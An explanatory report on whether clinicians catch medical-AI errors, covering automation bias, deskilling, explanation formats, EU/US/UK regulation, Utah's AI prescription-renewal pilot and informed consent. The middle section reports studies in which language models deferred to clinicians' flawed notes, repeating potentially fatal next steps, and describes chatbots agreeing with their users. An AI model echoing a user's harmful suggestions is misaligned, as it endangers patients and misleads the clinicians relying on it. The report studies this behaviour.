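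When an AI misses a disease, it produces no finding for the doctor to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers are reassured when the AI leaves an image unmarked. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently, missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes across 38,455 hospital stays. A doctor could not have discovered this by reviewing its alerts one by one.

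Doctors also defer to wrong advice from people. In another experiment in the same review, identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

### Rejecting right advice

Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, raises w. It gets less attention, perhaps because a doctor who ignores an AI's advice seems to be doing her job.

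In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a language model they built to look up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cite them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

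The published counts also show how CORA would have done with nobody checking it.

| 736 decisions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 215 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 128 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 92 | 87.5% |

CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, so e is 12.5%. Physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases, so c is 34%. They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which CORA was right, so w is about 10%, about twice the break-even rate of 4.8%. Physicians did better with CORA than without it, but worse than CORA alone.

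These were multiple-choice questions, so the physicians had no patient to examine and no information that CORA lacked. Still, the result fits a pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

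*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials. In the first, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' treatment than physicians without it, but took longer. In the second, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

### When the doctor steers the AI

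With a conversational system, e depends partly on what the doctor types, although the filter formula treats it as a property of the software. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published case records to 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first analyzed the case without a clinician's input. It then received the case again with a clinician's suspected diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway.

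When the models were given a clinician's notes, the share of runs in which their list of diagnoses had at least three in common with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Expert notes that included the right diagnosis led the models to list it more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, though some of this gain probably came from copying.

When the clinician's notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading notes also contained next steps that could hurt the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both on their highest reasoning settings.

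A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user undermines review in a way that is hard for the doctor to notice. If Ella's oncologist tells a chatbot that she is inclined to give 4,500 mg and asks for its assessment, an answer that agrees looks like a second opinion but may partly repeat her own. The AI is then most likely to be wrong when she is also wrong, and she is least likely to catch those errors.

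### Trials in which clinicians did better with AI

The best evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomised 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings.

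Finding more cancers could just mean finding more harmless ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows only that AI did no worse. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

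In the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy, though less consistently. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. But when Zhou's own hospital tried such a system for three months, detection did not improve, and the unit stopped using it.

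One possible reason for the difference from the written cases is that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image in seconds, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes this hypothesis, which nobody has tested directly.

MASAI and the colonoscopy trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it. They are good evidence for buying the software, but they don't show how much doctors add to the AI's performance, because no trial had a group in which the AI worked unsupervised.

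### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only while they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that doctors' skills had declined at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After introducing it, the centres used the software for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

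The study was observational, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for sex and age did not remove the effect. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also notes that the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Two other studies found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

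| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but after its removal their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked the software too much to use it well, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

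In Okumura and colleagues' three-year study at a single centre, doctors did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI, and those who had already been good at it improved. An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues studied doctors after AI had been withdrawn. Doctors who switch back and forth may look less carefully on days without AI, then recover once they know it won't be available. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, which would be consistent with this explanation. If so, the danger is greatest in hospitals where the AI is usually available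 but occasionally fails.

### Remedies and what they achieved

**Deciding first.** Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The physicians who used CORA all answered alone first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA contradicted it. Deciding first may also make AI suggestions less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. The results of Lopez and colleagues suggest that the doctor should write her answer down where the AI can't read it.

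**Explanations.** In principle, a doctor who sees the AI's reasons can spot bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased AI systems. *AI Consilium* reports that the biased advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove this effect. Later work has found that the kind of explanation matters.

Spitzer and colleagues randomised 101 American radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The ranges in the table reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

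| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 wrong (e) | Wrong diagnoses they rejected | Right diagnoses they rejected (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 25% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 35% | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 70% | 6–9% |

Step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over radiologists working alone. The list of five diagnoses, which resembles how doctors are taught to think, worked worst. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that the list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to explain its steps. In cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

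The formula's assumptions also fail in the third row. If radiologists in that group had reached the right diagnosis every time they rejected a wrong one, they would have been wrong in about 13% of cases. But every group of radiologists was wrong more often than GPT-4 alone, which was wrong in 20%. Roughly half or more of the wrong diagnoses that the third-row group rejected must therefore have been replaced by another wrong diagnosis.

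In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations that seemed to support the AI system CORA's answers helped physicians correct their own errors but also led them to abandon correct answers. When CORA was right and physicians were wrong, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and physicians were right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought there was one. Source links are therefore useful when the source really supports the answer, but a plausible source makes a wrong answer more dangerous.

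The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 physicians it randomised were trained and only their access to the model varied. Hospitals can reasonably require a course, but they have little basis for relying on it as a safeguard.

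**Stated uncertainty.** In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

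Clinicians can also tell the model when they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues found that, when told in the prompt that the clinician was unsure, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good notes. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%.

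Breast screening offers the best test of adding AI as another independent reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the images went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had marked them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus AI did better than conventional reading. This arrangement prevents automation bias at the first reading because radiologists haven't seen the AI's output. However, it doesn't save work, which is often why hospitals buy AI.

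### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A reviewer improves on the AI's decisions if her overrides are right more often than wrong, assuming a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents. She can do this even if she is less accurate than the AI overall. For example, a mediocre oncologist can improve on an excellent system by intervening only when she sees that a patient's weight was mistyped. Even a very good oncologist may make the results worse if she intervenes whenever she would have chosen differently.

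Under the same formula, if Oncology-AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and oncologists still catch 40% of its errors, they can override only 0.4% of its good recommendations, or 4 in 990, before they add more errors than they remove. None of the experiments above recorded a w near that low. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians on hard cases suggests that more and more reviewers will face this problem.

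*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results were statistically consistent with no loss in cancer detection. Adding a radiologist to the AI may therefore have helped a little, but the study gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

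Written cases are probably the hardest test for human review. The doctor and the AI receive the same text, which somebody has already checked and condensed, so the doctor can't notice that the patient looks much sicker than the file suggests or that a blood result belongs to someone else. At the bedside, doctors may catch a larger share of these errors. But they may catch a smaller share of AI errors overall, because a tired doctor on a ward sees far fewer errors than the three in six that Qazi and colleagues planted, and has less reason to look for them. Trials comparing patients' outcomes with and without human review of the same AI would settle the question, but few exist.

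Hospitals can choose which recommendations a doctor reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 doses with 50 errors, suppose Oncology-AI flags 100 recommendations as uncertain, and 30 of the errors are among them. If the oncologists review only those 100, still catching 40% of errors and wrongly overriding 5% of good doses, they would correct 12 bad doses and spoil 3.5 good ones. That would leave 41.5 errors, compared with 77.5 when they reviewed every dose.

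Selective review works only if the system's errors are concentrated among the cases it flags. The 20 errors in the 900 unflagged doses reach patients unless a pharmacist's check, a maximum-dose rule or an audit stops them. If Ella is one of those patients, her doctor never had a recommendation to accept or reject.

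## What regulators and professional bodies require

Few rules require a doctor to approve every AI recommendation. More often, rules require the developer to make review possible or the hospital to appoint reviewers, while professional bodies hold the doctor responsible for the decision.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the developers ("providers") and the deployers of "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body has to assess it under the Medical Device Regulation before sale. This covers most diagnostic and decision-support software and would almost certainly cover Oncology-AI.

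Article 14 of the Act applies to the design of the system. The developer must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case
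- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Oncology-AI's developer might comply by displaying the weight and blood counts behind each dose, stating which kinds of patients were missing from its tests, and letting the doctor enter a different dose. Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every dose. The oversight it requires depends on a system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it, so software that clears scans without a radiologist could also comply.

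Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use.

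A hospital that controls the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. A patient like Ella may not consult a lawyer within that time. If no other law requires the hospital to keep the logs longer, deleting them after six months could destroy the best evidence of what her doctor saw on the screen.

A developer or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and none of this money goes to the injured patient. However, each member state decides to what extent public bodies such as state hospitals can be fined.

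None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed them to 2 August 2028 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including those that triage emergency patients, the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their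 makers significantly change the design.

Taylor Wessing reports that device industry associations wanted more than a delay and lobbied for a single set of rules under the Medical Device Regulation, and that Parliament at first proposed something similar. The final compromise kept both the AI Act and the Regulation in force, but it lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that a feature added for convenience no longer makes a device high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This change would not exempt Oncology-AI, because a wrong dose endangers health. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

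Until August 2028, Oncology-AI's developer mainly has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation. It must show that the product is safe and performs as intended, reduce the risk of user error, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. If the developer doesn't meet these requirements, the outside assessor can suspend its certificate and national authorities can take the product off the market. But the Regulation has no equivalent of the list in Article 14 of the AI Act, and it covers manufacturers much more closely than hospitals. A hospital that gives its oncologists no training in Oncology-AI may breach national law or its own duty of care, but it does not yet breach Article 26 of the AI Act.

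### The American test for decision support

In the United States, whether a clinician can check software's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitor.
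2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that marks tumours on a scan fails the first condition. Oncology-AI, which reads Ella's file, could meet the first three. The fourth would depend on whether her doctor could see why it recommended 4,500 mg and compare the reasons with the evidence. If the doctor sees only a dose from a model that nobody can explain, the tool is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA can respond to unauthorised sales with warning letters, product seizures or a court order.

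The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Clinician's Veto* that autonomous agents remain under FDA regulation and that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous AI prescribing service.

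The fourth condition covers what the software allows doctors to do, not whether they do it. Ella's doctor could ignore every reason and reference on her screen, and the software would still be exempt. The exemption therefore relies most on human review for products that no regulator has tested. Yet the experiments with cited sources and explanations show that a plausible justification can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The FDA can't fix this by giving doctors orders, because it regulates products and not the practice of medicine.

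The FDA was considering a new framework for AI devices in late 2026. The American Medical Association has called for the agency to base its oversight of generative AI on risk.

### Discrimination, state law and medical boards

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

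Suppose Ella is Black and her dose depends on her kidney function. Some older formulas for estimating kidney function added a correction for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear to work better and could raise the dose of a drug the kidneys clear. Her doctor might see only the final estimate. Under the rule, her hospital should ask which formula the tool uses. What the hospital can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on its size and resources, and on what the developer told it. The federal health department investigates complaints and can ultimately cut off a hospital's funding.

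Several states have gone further and reserved some decisions for humans. Since January 2025, California has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may make those decisions. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records it creates, with civil penalties for violations. Illinois prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. None of these laws specifies how long or how careful the clinician's review must be.

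State medical boards can discipline doctors. In April 2024 their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, advised that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its recommendations. A board that follows this advice would not accept "the computer recommended it" as an explanation from Ella's doctor for the dose.

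The American Medical Association took a similar position in June 2026, when its governing assembly adopted policies on AI in clinical decisions and insurance coverage. It says AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. In coverage decisions, the Association opposes replacing a physician's review with either autonomous or semiautonomous systems. It says that when AI contributes to a refusal, insurers should disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind it. It also wants these insurance tools audited every year and whenever the model, its training data or the guidelines change significantly. For decision support, it plans to work with regulators and developers on standards for citing evidence, validating tools and explaining their output.

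These policies bind nobody. The Association can lobby, but it can't fine an insurer or suspend a doctor's licence. Its principles also serve its interests, because physicians would lose work and authority to autonomous systems. This does not make the policy wrong, but the June statement contains no evidence that physician review makes AI-supported care safer.

### The United Kingdom, the WHO and China

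The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software as a device. Manufacturers must register their software, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA can restrict or remove unsafe products. Much stand-alone software still falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products, though the MHRA plans to move many products into higher classes.

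In England, NHS safety standards cover part of what Article 26 would cover in the EU. Both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that installs it must keep a hazard log and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. If Oncology-AI fills in the order form by default, the hospital should record in its log the risk that a doctor accepts a wrong dose without noticing, and what it has done about that risk.

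The General Medical Council applies its ordinary professional standards to doctors who use AI. They must work within their competence, keep proper records and take responsibility for their decisions. A tribunal can suspend doctors who fall seriously short of these standards or strike them off the medical register.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health makes human control of medical decisions its first principle, and its later guidance on large generative models warns of automation bias. Neither is binding, but governments can write either into law.

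China has one of the most explicit rules. National regulations issued in 2022 for online medical care prohibit AI software from replacing a doctor in a consultation and from automatically generating prescriptions.

### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. By the end of the trial, most renewals are meant to reach the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily relax state rules for companies that want to test AI products.

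The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

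*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a wrong decision about even a routine renewal of these drugs can lead to a serious bleed or a stroke.

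A renewal proceeds as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests.
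4. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers her to a physician.
5. The pharmacist learns that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician. The patient can ask for one at any point.

Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports that include how often its system and the physicians agree, and the state can end the trial at any time.

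Under the agreement, Utah promises not to enforce certain licensing and conduct rules against Doctronic, or against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal and who has no direct contact with the patient. Harmed patients keep every legal remedy they had before, so the named physician can still be sued, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state offices that signed the agreement. This protection from discipline is unusual, because professional rules elsewhere hold the person who signs responsible.

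Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. According to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026), federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the trial immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, adjust the dose if necessary and look for new side effects and interactions. Without this, they said, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years.

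The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the trial was already operating at the standard of care. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applied mostly to the later ones. The officials also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the results with them. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the trial.

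The criticism seems to have had some effect. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's later slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, list stronger requirements on record access and continuity of care, outside validation of Doctronic's data, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug from the list.

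### Results so far

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and a physician disagreed as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

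Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

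At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question roughly 65 of those recommendations, and for about 22, neither physician would find renewal appropriate on the information available. Those 22 renewals would not necessarily harm anyone. A physician can stop them in the first phase, but in the third phase physicians sample only 5–10% of renewals, after the prescriptions have gone out, so they would see only one or two of the 22.

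The state told the board that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged decisions the system had already made, which invites automation bias. They also relied on the information the system had collected, so if it failed to ask about a recent fall, a physician could approve the same unsafe renewal of a blood thinner. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, objected to renewals without a physician's prior review and argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

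The safety record has a similar weakness. If none of the 250 patients in the first phase is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80. That would be the rate for the system with a physician who can block its mistakes, but the later phases remove that physician from most cases.

The trial was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, seven months after launch. The report also says that physicians will check 10% of renewals in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every one. The state has since begun an independent review, which should be more informative than the company's figures, especially if the reviewers talk to patients before seeing the system's answer.

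Utah hasn't waited for that review. In October 2026 it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system treats adults with non-severe acne, prescribes only creams and other topical drugs, and chooses from treatment plans approved in advance. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its work daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. Sara Gerke, one of the legal scholars behind Ella's case, told the outlet that the trial raises unresolved questions of federal law, including whether the system is a medical device and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe.

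### What prescribers think

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. At most about 5% supported it for new prescriptions or for renewals of high-risk drugs. Support was highest for renewals of low-risk drugs, which Utah's trial mostly covers, but reached only 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

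About two-thirds of the clinicians (67.4%) would not permit AI to prescribe unless it handed over cases when its confidence fell below a set threshold and its confidence was calibrated. Confidence is calibrated when it matches actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the decisions a system makes with 90% confidence are right. On average, the clinicians rated a system with an uncalibrated threshold as less safe than one that never hands over cases, perhaps because people are reassured when an unreliable system does not hand over a case. Only 5.3% thought that AI companies should set the threshold.

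The survey also distinguished between uncertainty that arises because the evidence supports several treatments and uncertainty that arises because the system has data on too few similar patients. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% of clinicians wanted to see the competing options. When the system had data on too few similar patients, only 36.9% did, and 46.9% preferred to see the patient's data with no recommendation. Preferring no recommendation in that case makes sense as protection against automation bias.

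Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The survey measures what clinicians would accept rather than what is safe. Its suggestion about calibration is still useful for Utah, because Doctronic's agreement requires its system to refer complex or contradictory cases but doesn't require evidence that the system's confidence is accurate. LaRocco and colleagues admit that a system meeting all their conditions would look more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber.

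### What the rules leave to the clinician

The table compares these rules with the six conditions for catching errors.

| Condition | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | US exemption for decision support | Professional rules | Utah, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Developer must make limits and output understandable | Software must show the basis of its advice | Doctor must obtain what she needs | Mostly what the AI collected |
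| Competence | Hospital must choose trained overseers | Assumed | Doctor must know her limits | Licensed physicians trained in the programme |
| Time | "Necessary support", with no minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority to refuse | Required | Assumed | Assumed | Physician can block a renewal |
| Independent judgement | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Must be possible, need not happen | Expected, rarely checked | Physician reviews a decision already made |
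| Effect on the outcome | Overseers must be able to override or stop the system | Assumed | Assumed | Yes, but mostly lost in later phases |

The rules cover information and authority better than time and independence. A regulator can check the first two by inspecting a product or reading a hospital's policy, but the other two depend on how the hospital organises a working day. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for independence, since planted errors still misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

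Regulators could check both. System logs can show how long a doctor had a recommendation open before accepting it, and a hospital could require her to enter her own dose first for a random sample of patients. None of these rules requires either measure. In 2028, a European hospital could comply with Article 26 by assigning oversight of Oncology-AI to a trained oncologist with full authority to override it, and still give her two minutes per patient and an order form with the dose already filled in. If she misses the error in Ella's dose, her professional regulator will still treat the decision as hers.

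## What patients must be told about AI in their care

Ella's doctor can order the chemotherapy, but it can't go ahead until Ella agrees. How well informed her decision is depends on the information that reaches her. The doctor knows the dose, its side effects, the alternatives and that Oncology-AI recommended it. She may not know how the tool has performed in women like Ella, because the developer never reported this or the hospital never passed it on. The doctor then chooses which of the facts she knows to mention in a short consultation. Ella can accept the dose, ask for a different one, seek a second opinion or refuse treatment.

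### What a doctor must disclose

American courts use one of two tests to decide what a doctor must tell a patient. Under the physician-based test, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances, as the Kansas Supreme Court held in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960. Under the patient-based test, the doctor must disclose whatever is material, meaning anything a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider important in deciding whether to have the treatment. This test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man whose surgeon had not warned him that an operation for back pain could paralyse him. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the states are split roughly evenly between the two tests, and that some require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

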